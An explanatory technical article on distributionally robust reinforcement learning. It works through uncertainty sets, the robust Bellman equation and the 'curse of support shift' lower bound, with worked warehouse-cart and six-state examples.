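# Worst-case robust reinforcement learning from nominal data: the off-dynamics information bottleneck

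## What is worst-case robust reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The agent often trains in one environment, typically a simulator, and then works in another that behaves somewhat differently. Worst-case robust reinforcement learning, which many papers call "distributionally robust", prepares the agent for that difference. The designer specifies a set of environments around the training environment, and the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward in the environment from that set where it does worst.

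*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the underlying mathematical model to 1973 and says that research on it became an active field in the mid-2000s. Much of the current interest comes from the "sim-to-real gap", the mismatch between a simulated environment and the real one. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) names healthcare, inventory control and autonomous driving as fields where real data are costly or unavailable, so developers train in simulation and have to accept the mismatch.

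### States, actions and value

Suppose a cart carries parcels through a warehouse. At each time step it is in one of three *states*: in the fast lane, in the slow lane, or stuck. The reward for each step is 1 in the fast lane, 0.6 in the slow lane, and 0 when stuck. In either lane the cart has two *actions*, hurrying and driving carefully. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. On the dry floor where the cart trains, hurrying leads to the fast lane with probability 0.6, to the slow lane with probability 0.1, and to getting stuck with probability 0.3. Careful driving always leads to the slow lane. A stuck cart always returns to the slow lane on the next step, whatever action it takes.

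These ingredients make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. An *episode* is one run of fixed length $H$, the horizon; here $H=3$, and every episode starts in the slow lane. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state and step. Its *value* at state $s$ and step $h$ is the total reward it can expect from there to the end of the episode:

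$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_h=s\Big].$$

On the dry floor, a cart that always hurries has an expected reward of 0.6 at the first step, 0.66 at the second and 0.642 at the third, or about 1.90 in all. This is better than always driving carefully, which gets exactly 1.80.

Many papers replace the fixed horizon with an endless run and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Then $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of $H$, as Chen, Chi and colleagues explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

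### The uncertainty set and the robust value

Now suppose that the floor may be wet on the day the cart starts work, and that nobody knows how wet. The dry-floor probabilities are the *nominal dynamics* $P$. Around them the designer draws an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}_\rho(P)$, which contains all transition probabilities within a chosen distance of the nominal ones. That distance is the *radius* $\rho$. A Markov decision process whose dynamics may be any member of such a set is a *robust Markov decision process*. The *robust value* of a policy is the lowest expected return that any member of the set gives it:

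$$V_h^{\pi,\rho}(s)=\inf_{\tilde P\in\,\mathcal{U}_\rho(P)} V_h^{\pi,\tilde P}(s).$$

The member that produces this lowest return is the policy's *worst-case dynamics*, and two policies may have different ones. An optimal robust policy is one with the highest robust value. Grand-Clément describes the problem as a zero-sum game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, or "Nature", then picks the dynamics. The adversary is a mathematical device. Real changes in the dynamics, such as a wet floor, aren't chosen to harm the agent, but the designer wants to be safe against the worst case.

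This definition is too general to compute with, so almost all the theory adds a condition called state-action *rectangularity*. Under this condition, the set is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair, so the transition probabilities for each pair can vary independently of the others. In a model with a fixed horizon, they can also vary independently at each time step.

Rectangularity can make the worst case too pessimistic, as an example from Grand-Clément shows. An agent returns to a start state every second period. Exactly one of its two actions there leads to a rewarding state and the other leads to a worthless one, but the agent does not know which is which. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy without memory chooses by coin toss each time and has a worst-case return of about 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin only the first time, observes where the chosen action leads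 and then sticks to the good action guarantees about 4.29. Rectangularity removes the constraint that exactly one action is good. The set then also contains dynamics in which both actions lead to the worthless state, so every policy has a robust value of zero. Similarly, a wet floor in the warehouse would presumably affect both lanes in much the same way, but a rectangular set leaves out that connection.

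The condition makes the problem tractable. Grand-Clément shows that without it, even deciding whether a given policy's worst-case return falls below some threshold can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. The proof links this question to that of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. A weaker condition requires perturbations to be independent across states but allows them to be linked across the actions within a state. It keeps much of the tractability, though the best policy may then have to randomise.

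With state-action rectangularity, robust values obey a recursion that runs backwards from the end of the episode. Write $Q_h^{\star}(s,a)$ for the best robust value available after taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and set $V_{H+1}^{\star}=0$. The *robust Bellman equation* is

$$Q_h^{\star}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\inf_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{U}_\rho(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{h+1}^{\star}(s'),\qquad V_h^{\star}(s)=\max_a Q_h^{\star}(s,a).$$

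The robust Bellman equation replaces the ordinary equation's expectation under the nominal dynamics with an infimum. It splits one large search over all possible dynamics into many small ones, each over the distribution of a single next state.

### Three ways to measure a change in the dynamics

The shape of the set depends on how one measures the distance between two distributions. Let $q$ be the nominal distribution of the next state and $p$ a candidate for the altered one. Three measures dominate the literature:

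$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_{s}|p(s)-q(s)|,\qquad \chi^2(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s}\frac{(p(s)-q(s))^2}{q(s)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s}p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

*Total variation* (TV) is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn $q$ into $p$. The *χ² divergence* squares each change in probability, divides it by the nominal probability, and sums the results, so adding probability to a rare next state increases it sharply. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average, under $p$, of the logarithm of the ratio of $p$ to $q$. Only TV is a distance in the strict sense, because the other two can change when $p$ and $q$ are swapped.

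For a hurrying cart, the nominal distribution over fast lane, slow lane and stuck is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Suppose a wet floor changes it to (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). Between the two distributions, the total variation is 0.3, the χ² divergence is 0.45 and the KL divergence is about 0.21. A radius is therefore meaningful only if the measure is specified.

The difference is sharper for careful driving, whose nominal distribution is (0, 1, 0). If a wet floor changes it to (0, 0.7, 0.3), the total variation is again 0.3, but both divergences are infinite because the cart can now get stuck, which had nominal probability zero. A χ² or KL set of any finite radius therefore excludes this change, while a large enough TV set includes it under the plain definition above. Lu and colleagues point out that earlier papers on TV sets defined the distance in a way that implicitly ruled out next states with nominal probability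 zero, and they drop that restriction.

Other sets in use include those based on $L_p$ distances and on "R-contamination", in which an arbitrary distribution replaces a fixed share of the nominal one (*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, 2026).

### Finding the worst case by moving probability

One can find the worst case under total variation by hand. Suppose $\rho=0.3$ and the cart is making its last decision, so only the final state's reward remains. The next-state values are 1 for the fast lane, 0.6 for the slow lane and 0 for being stuck.

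If the cart hurries, the nominal expectation is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.66. The set allows 0.3 of probability to move. The most harmful move shifts it from the best next state to the worst, which turns (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) into (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and lowers the expectation to 0.36. With a radius above 0.6, the fast lane would run out of probability and the remainder would come from the slow lane.

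If the cart drives carefully, all the nominal probability is on the slow lane. Moving 0.3 of it to "stuck" lowers the expectation from 0.60 to 0.42. Hurrying has a higher expectation than driving carefully on the dry floor (0.66 against 0.60) but a lower one in the worst case (0.36 against 0.42). The expectation falls less for careful driving because the probability that moves comes from the slow lane rather than the best state.

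The robust Bellman equation extends the calculation back one step. A stuck cart will be in the slow lane at the next step under nominal dynamics, so its worst-case future value is also 0.42. The optimal robust values at step 2 are therefore 1.42 in the fast lane, 1.02 in the slow lane and 0.42 when stuck. From the slow lane at step 1, the worst-case future value is 0.78 for hurrying and 0.84 for careful driving. Careful driving is the right choice throughout, and adding the first reward of 0.6 to 0.84 gives an optimal robust value of 1.44.

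| Policy | Expected return on the dry floor | Robust value, TV radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always hurry | 1.90 | 1.36 |
| Always drive carefully | 1.80 | 1.44 |

Papers differ on whether they include the factor ½ in the definition of total variation. Some leave it out and use the $L_1$ distance, which is twice as large; *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021), for example, states its bounds for an $L_1$ ball. An $L_1$ radius of 0.3 therefore lets only 0.15 of probability move. With that radius, both actions at the cart's last decision would have a worst-case expectation of 0.51, and careful driving would no longer have an advantage. Papers also use different symbols for the radius. Chen and colleagues write it as σ, and *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* writes it as δ.

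### The dual formula

Moving probability by hand requires the full nominal distribution, which a learner does not have. An equivalent expression, the *dual formula*, gets around this. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, and for any function $V$ of the next state,

$$\inf_{p:\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\rho}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q}\big[\min(V(s'),\eta)\big]-\rho\,\big(\eta-\min_{s'}V(s')\big)\Big\},$$

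where the single number $\eta$ ranges between the lowest and the highest value of $V$. Lu and colleagues prove an equivalent version for TV sets that allow new next states.

The formula expresses the same removal of probability. The first term caps every next-state value at the ceiling $\eta$. The second subtracts the loss from moving an amount $\rho$ of probability from the ceiling down to the lowest value. Raising the ceiling increases the result as long as the nominal probability of next-state values above it exceeds $\rho$, so the best ceiling is where the top $\rho$ of the probability begins. For the hurrying cart, the best ceiling is 1, and the formula gives 0.66 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.36. For careful driving, the best ceiling is 0.6, which gives 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.42.

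The only expectation on the right-hand side is under the nominal distribution $q$, so a learner can estimate it from nominal samples. Suppose the cart hurries 100 times on the dry floor and ends up in the fast lane 58 times, in the slow lane 11 times and stuck 31 times. The average next-state value is 0.646, and the estimated worst case is 0.346, close to the true 0.36. Learning a robust policy from nominal data is conceivable because the cart can estimate how badly hurrying could go on a wet floor without ever having driven on one.

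The formula's other input is the lowest value that $V$ takes at any state. At the last step, this is a known reward. At earlier steps, it is a robust value that depends on what can happen after the worst state, and nominal data may contain little information about a state that the nominal dynamics rarely or never reach. For example, data from a cart that always drives carefully on a dry floor contain no examples of a stuck cart getting free.

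Chen and colleagues give a similar one-variable formula for χ² sets. Its penalty depends on the nominal variance of the capped values, and the formula does not include a separate lowest value.

### Limited data and changed dynamics

Uncertainty sets serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to account for limited data, which is how Grand-Clément introduces them. The transition probabilities are estimated from a finite record, and the set is drawn around the estimate so that it should contain the true probabilities. If it does so with probability 95%, then a policy that is optimal for the set achieves at least its worst-case return over the set with at least that probability. The set should shrink as the record grows. The standard error of the estimated chance of getting stuck is about 0.046 after 100 attempts at hurrying and about 0.005 after 10,000.

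In its second use, the radius expresses a judgement about how far the dynamics may change at deployment, for example because the floor is wet. A million more runs on a dry floor would determine the dry-floor probabilities almost exactly, but would not reduce the uncertainty about how water might change them. The radius therefore stays fixed while the learner collects data. The bottleneck results concern this second use.

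Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*. Their method ultimately aims at the best policy for the true training environment. It is cautious early in training and becomes less so as data accumulate, with an adjustment for uncertainty that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ observations. They describe most robust reinforcement learning, by contrast, as protection against a model that is wrong. Sampling error still affects that second problem, because the learner must estimate the centre of the uncertainty set from finite data, and errors in the centre carry over into the estimated robust values.

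### Sources of nominal data and measures of success

A learner can obtain nominal data in three ways. With a *generative model*, it picks any state and action and receives a sampled next state, as often as it likes. Lu and colleagues distinguish this from an ordinary simulator, which may only be able to run episodes from the start. A *recorded dataset* is a fixed collection of past transitions that the learner cannot add to, so how well it can learn depends on the dataset's *coverage*, meaning how well the data represent the states and actions that matter for the policy. In *online interaction*, the learner chooses its actions but always begins from the start state of the nominal environment, so it sees only the states its policies reach.

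In the warehouse, a learner with a generative model could query it directly to find out what happens to a stuck cart. A learner with a dataset could find out only if some recorded cart had got stuck. An online learner would have to get stuck first, which on the dry floor requires hurrying.

One of the theory's two main measures of success is *sample complexity*, the number of samples or episodes a method needs to find, usually with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within a stated error $\varepsilon$ of the best. With a generative model or a dataset, the samples are individual transitions, whereas Lu and colleagues count episodes of online interaction, each with $H$ steps.

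*Robust regret* applies to online interaction and adds up the shortfall over training. If the learner uses policy $\pi^k$ in episode $k$, its robust regret after $K$ episodes is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V_1^{\star}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi^k,\rho}(s_1)\Big),$$

where $s_1$ is the start state and both terms are robust values. A cart that hurries in every episode adds 0.084 each time, the unrounded gap between the two robust values in the table, and so its regret grows in proportion to $K$. Its dry-floor returns give no hint of this. They average 1.90, better than the 1.80 of the careful cart, whose robust regret is zero.

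The average shortfall per episode shrinks to zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, but not if regret grows in proportion to $K$. If regret grows like $C\sqrt{K}$ for some constant $C$, the average shortfall is $C/\sqrt{K}$. A policy picked at random from those used during training then has an expected shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ once $K$ reaches $C^2/\varepsilon^2$, so a bound on regret gives a bound on sample complexity.

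## Why can nominal data miss the states that decide the worst case?

With the dual formula, a learner can estimate the worst next step from nominal samples only if it also knows the lowest value of any state. Nominal data contain only states that the policy reaches under the nominal dynamics, so they can miss states that affect the robust value because the worst-case dynamics lead to them. For example, a cart that always drives carefully never gets stuck on the dry floor, so its data include no stuck states, but it may often get stuck on a wet floor.

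### Nominal and worst-case visits

*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this mismatch with two probabilities. The *nominal visitation probability* $d_h^\pi(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ under the nominal dynamics. The *worst-case visitation probability* $q_h^\pi(s)$ is the same probability under the worst-case dynamics for $\pi$.

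A learner that runs $\pi$ for $K$ episodes can expect $K\,d_h^\pi(s)$ visits to $s$ at step $h$, so $d$ governs the amount of data. The cost of a mistake depends on $q$ instead. For a policy that picks action $\pi_h(s)$ in state $s$,

$$V_1^{\star}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi,\rho}(s_1)\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s}q_h^{\pi}(s)\,\Big[V_h^{\star}(s)-Q_h^{\star}(s,\pi_h(s))\Big].$$

The bracket is the robust value the policy loses through its choice in that state, if it behaves optimally afterwards. For the cart that always hurries, the bracket is 0.06 at step 1 and 0.06 in either lane at step 2. Under its worst-case dynamics, the cart has only a 0.4 chance of being in a lane at step 2. The sum is therefore 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.084, which equals the gap between its robust value and the best robust value.

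*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) gives a version of this relation for discounted problems and states it as an equality. In general it is only a bound, because the dynamics that are worst for one policy may not be worst for another. The corresponding formula in ordinary reinforcement learning is an equality, with ordinary values in the bracket and $d$ in place of $q$.

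There is some reason to expect $d$ and $q$ to differ most at low-value states, because worst-case dynamics move probability towards these states and a policy that does well in training tends to avoid them. As the policy improves, it may therefore collect less data about them.

### What the dual formula leaves unknown

The robust Bellman equation computes values backwards in time, so an error in the value of a later state carries over into the value of every earlier state from which the worst-case dynamics can reach it. Suppose the data determine everything about the two lanes but include no stuck carts. Let $x$ be the robust value of being stuck at step 2. It could be as low as 0, if a stuck cart stays stuck, or as high as 0.7, if the nominal dynamics always return it to the fast lane and the worst case takes away 0.3.

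From the slow lane at step 1, with a radius of 0.3, the worst-case future values are

$$\text{careful: } 0.714+0.3\,x,\qquad\qquad \text{hurrying: } 0.528+0.6\,x.$$

The true $x$ is 0.42, which gives 0.84 for careful driving and 0.78 for hurrying. If $x$ were above 0.62, hurrying would be better. So the right action in the slow lane, where the cart has plenty of data, depends on a state where it has none. With a million more samples from the slow lane, we could estimate the other numbers in these expressions very precisely, but we would learn nothing about $x$.

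The difficulty remains for χ² and KL sets, even though their formulas have no separate term for the lowest value. The formulas still average over the values of the next states, and the KL formula in He and colleagues averages $e^{-V/\nu}$ with $\nu > 0$, which gives extra weight to low values. A poorly known value at a rare next state can therefore distort the result.

### What exploration can change

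The obvious remedy is to explore. Many learning algorithms do this through *optimism*, adding a bonus to the estimated value of any action with little data behind it. He and colleagues use bonuses roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried an action in a given state. These bonuses lead the learner to visit unfamiliar parts of the environment.

This would work in the warehouse. An optimistic learner would assign a high value to being stuck, so it would hurry on purpose, get stuck in about three of every ten attempts, and soon learn $x$. It would succeed because one of its actions, hurrying, can lead to the unfamiliar state.

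A bonus changes only the learner's choice of actions. The nominal dynamics still draw the next state, so no exploration strategy can visit $s$ at step $h$ with a probability above

$$\max_{\pi} d_h^{\pi}(s).$$

If this maximum is one in a million, a learner needs about a million episodes on average to visit the state once, however large the bonus. If it is zero, the learner will never see the state. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that must explore before they know the reward, and so must cover the whole environment as well as they can. Even these learners cannot estimate the transitions accurately everywhere, because some states are too hard to reach under any policy. Lu and colleagues similarly note that data crucial for robustness may stay out of reach "even with a sophisticated exploration mechanism".

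### The supremal visitation ratio

To measure how far the two visitation probabilities can differ, He and colleagues define the *supremal visitation ratio*,

$$C_{vr}=\sup_{\pi,h,s}\frac{q_h^{\pi}(s)}{d_h^{\pi}(s)}.$$

The ratio is 1 when the radius is zero, since the two kinds of dynamics are then the same. It is infinite when some policy reaches a state under its worst-case dynamics that it never reaches under nominal dynamics (*support shift*). A ratio of 100 means some state is 100 times as likely to come up in the worst case as in training. He and colleagues assume the ratio grows no faster than a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, and their regret bounds increase with the ratio.

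The ratio's numerator and denominator use the same policy, which can make a problem look harder than it is. Suppose that careful driving on a dry floor gets the cart stuck with probability 0.001 rather than never. With a TV radius of 0.3, the worst-case probability is 0.301, so the ratio is at least 301. But hurrying gets the cart stuck 30% of the time, so the learner can hurry to collect data on being stuck and then go back to careful driving. A moderate ratio ensures that each policy collects data on the states that matter for it. A very large ratio suggests that the data may be out of reach, but another policy may still be able to collect them.

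### Why rare states matter little in ordinary reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning also has states that no policy can reach often, but there they are mostly harmless. Jin and colleagues call a state $\delta$-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it with probability at least $\delta$. With $S$ states, $H$ steps and a target error of $\varepsilon$, they set $\delta=\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$ and ignore states at the steps where they are not $\delta$-significant. If each step's reward is at most 1, a mistake loses at most $H$ in total reward. Every policy reaches an ignored state with probability below $\delta$ at each such step, so mistakes across all ignored states and all $H$ steps reduce the expected total reward by at most $S\times H\times\delta\times H=\varepsilon/2$.

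Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, rely on the same fact. They bound the error in a policy's estimated value, up to constants and logarithms, by a sum over states and actions. Each term is the probability of a visit multiplied by $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples from that state and action. To see what this implies, suppose that the policy collects its own data for $K$ episodes, so that $n$ is about $Kd$. A state's contribution to the error is then roughly

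$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{Kd}}=\sqrt{\frac{d}{K}}.$$

As a state becomes rarer, the estimate of its transitions gets worse, but the learner uses that estimate less often. The second effect is stronger, so the state's contribution to the error shrinks to zero.

For a robust value, the worst-case probability replaces the one in the numerator, but the number of samples still depends on the nominal probability:

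$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{Kd}}=\sqrt{\frac{q}{K}}\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{d}}.$$

If $q$ stays the same while $d$ falls, the contribution now grows until the error is as large as the range of possible values allows. Under a TV set, $q$ can easily stay the same, because the worst-case dynamics can add up to $\rho$ to the probability of a bad next state, however rare that state is in training. The threshold used by Jin and colleagues therefore gives no protection, because a state may fall far below it under nominal dynamics and still come up in a third of all episodes in the worst case.

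### A six-state example

He and colleagues built a small problem where you can calculate all of this by hand. An episode has three steps and starts in $s_0$. Whatever the learner does there, the nominal dynamics lead to $s_1$ with probability $\beta$ and to $s_2$ with probability $1-\beta$. State $s_2$ always leads to $s_5$, which has a reward of ½.

In $s_1$ the learner has ten actions. The best action leads to $s_3$, where the reward is 1, with probability 5/6, and each of the other nine leads there with probability 1/2. Otherwise the episode ends in $s_4$ with no reward. Only the choice in $s_1$ affects the reward.

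The uncertainty set uses total variation with a radius of 1/3. In the worst case, the right action in $s_1$ reaches $s_3$ with probability ½ and a wrong one with probability 1/6, so the value of $s_1$ is ½ or 1/6, depending on the action. The value of $s_2$ is ½, so the worst-case dynamics also move 1/3 of the probability at the start from $s_2$ to $s_1$. This move does no harm if the learner always takes the right action in $s_1$, because the two states then have equal value. Any chance of a wrong action makes $s_1$ worse than $s_2$, so the move then lowers the learner's worst-case value.

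These values assume that the worst case can only reweight transitions that occur under the nominal dynamics. Under the plain definition of a TV set, a third of the probability from $s_2$ could go to a worthless state instead of $s_5$, which would change the results.

For $\beta=0.01$ and the right action in $s_1$, the visitation probabilities are as follows.

| State | Nominal | Worst case | Ratio |
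|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ (the choice) | 0.010 | 0.343 | 34 |
| $s_2$ | 0.990 | 0.657 | 0.66 |
| $s_3$ (reward 1) | 0.0083 | 0.172 | 21 |
| $s_4$ (reward 0) | 0.0017 | 0.172 | 103 |
| $s_5$ (reward ½) | 0.990 | 0.657 | 0.66 |

The supremal ratio is $3+1/\beta$, or 103 here, and occurs at $s_4$, where the learner has nothing left to decide. At $s_1$, where the learner makes its decision, the ratio is only $1+1/(3\beta)$, or about 34. The supremal ratio therefore overstates the mismatch at $s_1$, although both ratios grow in proportion to $1/\beta$ when $\beta$ is small.

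In 1,000 episodes, the learner can expect about ten visits to $s_1$, or one for each action. That is far too few to identify the right action, which will probably lead to $s_3$, as will four or five of the nine wrong ones. The learner would need about 14 trials of each action for the difference between the right one and a given wrong one to be twice its standard error. Trying every action that often would take 140 visits, or about 14,000 episodes. A learner can divide its visits better, for instance by dropping actions that look bad early on, but it cannot visit $s_1$ more often, because no action in $s_0$ changes the probability of reaching it.

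A wrong action lowers the chance of the reward in $s_3$ by 1/3 under either kind of dynamics. Under nominal dynamics, this matters in one episode out of 100, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.003, from a best possible return of 0.503. Under worst-case dynamics, the expected loss is 0.343 × 1/3, or about 0.114, from a best possible return of 0.5. Picking an action at random would therefore lose an ordinary learner less than 1% of its return, but could lose a robust learner 23%.

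He et al. ran their optimistic algorithm, Online Robust Bellman Iteration (ORBIT), on this problem for 1,000 episodes at different values of $\beta$. They tested the learned policies in the worst-case environment, averaged the reward over 2,000 runs and repeated the experiment 50 times. The best policy earns ½ in that environment at every value of $\beta$, but the learned policies earned less as $\beta$ fell and the ratio rose.

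A wrong action loses $(\beta+1/3)/3$ in the worst case, which gets slightly smaller as $\beta$ falls. The growing shortfall must therefore come from more frequent mistakes, as one would expect if the problem is a lack of data. However, the test covered a modest range. In the slides that He and colleagues presented in June 2025, the plot's axis ends near a ratio of 20, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.06 and some 60 visits to $s_1$. The case of $\beta=0.01$ lies well beyond that. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of rarity, because $\beta$ controls both.

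### Names for the problem

Lu and colleagues introduced the phrase "curse of support shift" in April 2024. The narrow sense covers states that the worst-case environment reaches but the training environment never does, and they proved that efficient learning is then impossible in general. They also use the phrase more broadly for states that training reaches with only a tiny probability, such as $2^{-H}$ in an episode of $H$ steps, which is about one in a million when $H = 20$.

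He and colleagues call the problem an "information deficit" and emphasize states that are rare in training rather than absent from it. Ghosh, Atia and Wang adopted the term in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (August 2025), but they hold that χ² and KL sets avoid the problem. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results of He and colleagues, whose lower bounds on regret grow with the visitation ratio for χ² and KL sets as well as TV sets.

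*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, December 2025) uses the term "information bottlenecks" to mean that learners may rarely or never observe transitions that are critical in the worst case. It attributes these bottlenecks to the task being "off-dynamics", meaning that the data come from one set of dynamics while the objective depends on another. The analysis assumes that the worst case never leads to a next state with zero probability under the nominal dynamics. This assumption excludes support shift in the narrow sense but still allows worst-case states that are rare under the nominal dynamics.

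The term "information bottleneck" has a different meaning in representation learning, where the designer deliberately limits how much information an agent's internal encoding keeps about its observations. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses such a limit to help agents cope with unfamiliar dynamics, so both meanings can appear in research on similar problems.

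## Can any algorithm succeed if the decisive states are never visited?

In the six-state example, the learner seldom reached the state where its choice mattered. Lu and colleagues prove that if the learner never reaches such a state, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal robust policy, however many episodes it runs. Their proof uses only two states, two actions and three steps.

### Two environments with identical data

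Each episode starts in a *good* state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step. The other state is *bad* and gives a reward of 0. Under the nominal dynamics, the agent stays in the good state whatever it does. In the warehouse, this would be a lane where no action can get the cart stuck as long as the floor is dry.

The agent's choice between actions 0 and 1 matters only in the bad state at step 2. There, one action leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a lower probability $q$. The better action is 0 in environment $\mathcal{M}_0$ and 1 in environment $\mathcal{M}_1$. The two environments are otherwise the same.

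The uncertainty set has radius $\rho \le q$ and uses the plain definition of total variation, which allows next states that have zero probability under the nominal model. The numbers below use $\rho=0.2$, $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$.

A learner that trains in either environment sees the good state three times per episode and collects a total reward of 3, whatever actions it takes. The data therefore have the same distribution in $\mathcal{M}_0$ and $\mathcal{M}_1$.

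### The cost of the wrong action

The robust values follow from the robust Bellman equation, starting at the last step. There, the values are simply the rewards, 1 and 0.

At step 2, the worst-case dynamics move probability $\rho$ from the good state to the bad one. An agent in the good state gets a reward of 1 at step 2 and collects the final reward with probability $1-\rho$, so its robust value is $1+(1-\rho)=2-\rho$. An agent in the bad state gets no reward at step 2, and its chance of the final reward falls to $p-\rho$ with the better action or $q-\rho$ with the worse one.

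At step 1 the agent is in the good state. The bad state has the lower value at step 2, so the worst-case dynamics again move $\rho$ of probability there:

$$V_1(\text{good})=1+(1-\rho)(2-\rho)+\rho\,V_2(\text{bad}).$$

| State and step | Robust value with the better action | Robust value with the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| Good, step 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, step 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Good, step 2 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
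| Bad, step 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Good, step 1 (start) | 2.58 | 2.50 |

Under the worst-case dynamics, the agent is in the bad state at step 2 in a fifth of all episodes, and the wrong action there lowers its chance of the final reward by 0.4. The wrong action therefore reduces the expected return by $\rho(p-q)=0.08$ per episode.

Lu and colleagues get the same figure from a general lower bound on the gap between the best policy and any other, a counterpart to the upper bound in the previous section. The bound sums what the other policy loses through its choices in each state, weighted by how often the best policy would be in that state under its own worst-case dynamics. In the two-state example, the bound equals the actual gap.

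The condition $\rho\le q$ keeps the formula simple, but a larger radius also changes the problem itself. If $\rho$ lies between $q$ and $p$, the worse action has a value of zero in the bad state and the loss is $\rho(p-\rho)$. Once $\rho$ reaches $p$, both actions have a value of zero there, so neither choice causes a loss. Lu and colleagues get around their own result by assuming that the lowest robust value is zero, and this assumption relies on a similar effect.

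### A lower bound for every learner

Let $w_k$ be the probability that the learner's policy in episode $k$ picks action 1 in the bad state at step 2. This action is wrong in $\mathcal{M}_0$, so the policy loses $0.08\,w_k$ there, but it is right in $\mathcal{M}_1$, where the policy loses $0.08\,(1-w_k)$.

The learner may adapt $w_k$ to its data and may randomise. But the data have the same distribution in both environments, so the average of $w_k$ is also the same in both. The two expected losses therefore add up to 0.08 in every episode and to $0.08K$ over $K$ episodes. At least one of them must be half of that or more:

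$$\max_{\theta\in\{0,1\}}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Regret}_{\mathcal{M}_\theta}(K)\big]\;\ge\;\frac{\rho\,(p-q)}{2}\,K\;=\;0.04\,K.$$

A learner that always picks action 0 has no regret in $\mathcal{M}_0$ but loses 0.08 per episode in $\mathcal{M}_1$. One that picks its action by tossing a coin loses 0.04 per episode in both, so the bound for this pair of environments can't be improved.

The argument holds however much memory or computing power the learner has. The learner may even know $p$, $q$, $\rho$, the rewards and that only these two environments are possible. It lacks only the one bit of information that tells it which action is better, and no episode provides that bit.

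The same reasoning applies to sample complexity. No policy can have an error below 0.04 in both environments, because it would have to favour a different action in each. So for any learner and any number of episodes, there is an environment where the learner has at most a ½ probability of finding a policy with an error below 0.04.

To extend the result to longer episodes, Lu and colleagues chain $H$ copies of the example into an episode of $3H$ steps. At the first step of each new copy, the bad state has a reward of 1 and leads to the good state under the nominal dynamics. The two states are then equally valuable, so ending one copy in the bad state has no effect on the next. The losses from all copies add up, and the lower bound becomes $H\rho(p-q)K/2$, which gives the general result, a regret of order $\rho HK$. For a 30-step episode made of ten copies, the learner's average regret in some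 environment is at least 0.4 per episode, where the best possible robust value is 25.8.

The phrase "of order" omits the factor $p-q$. Since $\rho\le q<p<1$, this factor is smaller than $1-\rho$, so the bound from this construction weakens as the radius approaches 1. This is expected because a TV set of radius 1 contains all possible dynamics, so the learner needs no data.

### Why the returns do not reveal the mistake

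In the two-state example, every policy earns exactly 3 in every training episode, so a learner cannot use its returns, the usual measure of progress, to tell whether its policy has the right action. Testing the policy on fresh nominal episodes would not help either. The action matters only if the dynamics change. In the worst case, an agent in the bad state at step 2 then collects the final reward with probability 0.3 if it takes the wrong action and 0.7 if it takes the right one.

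A careful learner can at least detect that it lacks data on the bad state, because its visit count there is zero. From the rewards and the radius, it can bound $V_2(\text{bad})$ between 0 and 0.8, and hence its policy's robust value between 2.44 and 2.60. This interval is correct, but it is the same for both actions and never narrows.

Optimism doesn't help either, because no exploration bonus can take the learner to the bad state.

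### What the theorem excludes

The theorem shows that no algorithm that learns only by running episodes in the nominal environment can have robust regret that grows more slowly than $K$ in every robust Markov decision process with a TV set. Learning may still succeed in a particular environment. In the warehouse, for instance, the learner can collect the data it needs by hurrying.

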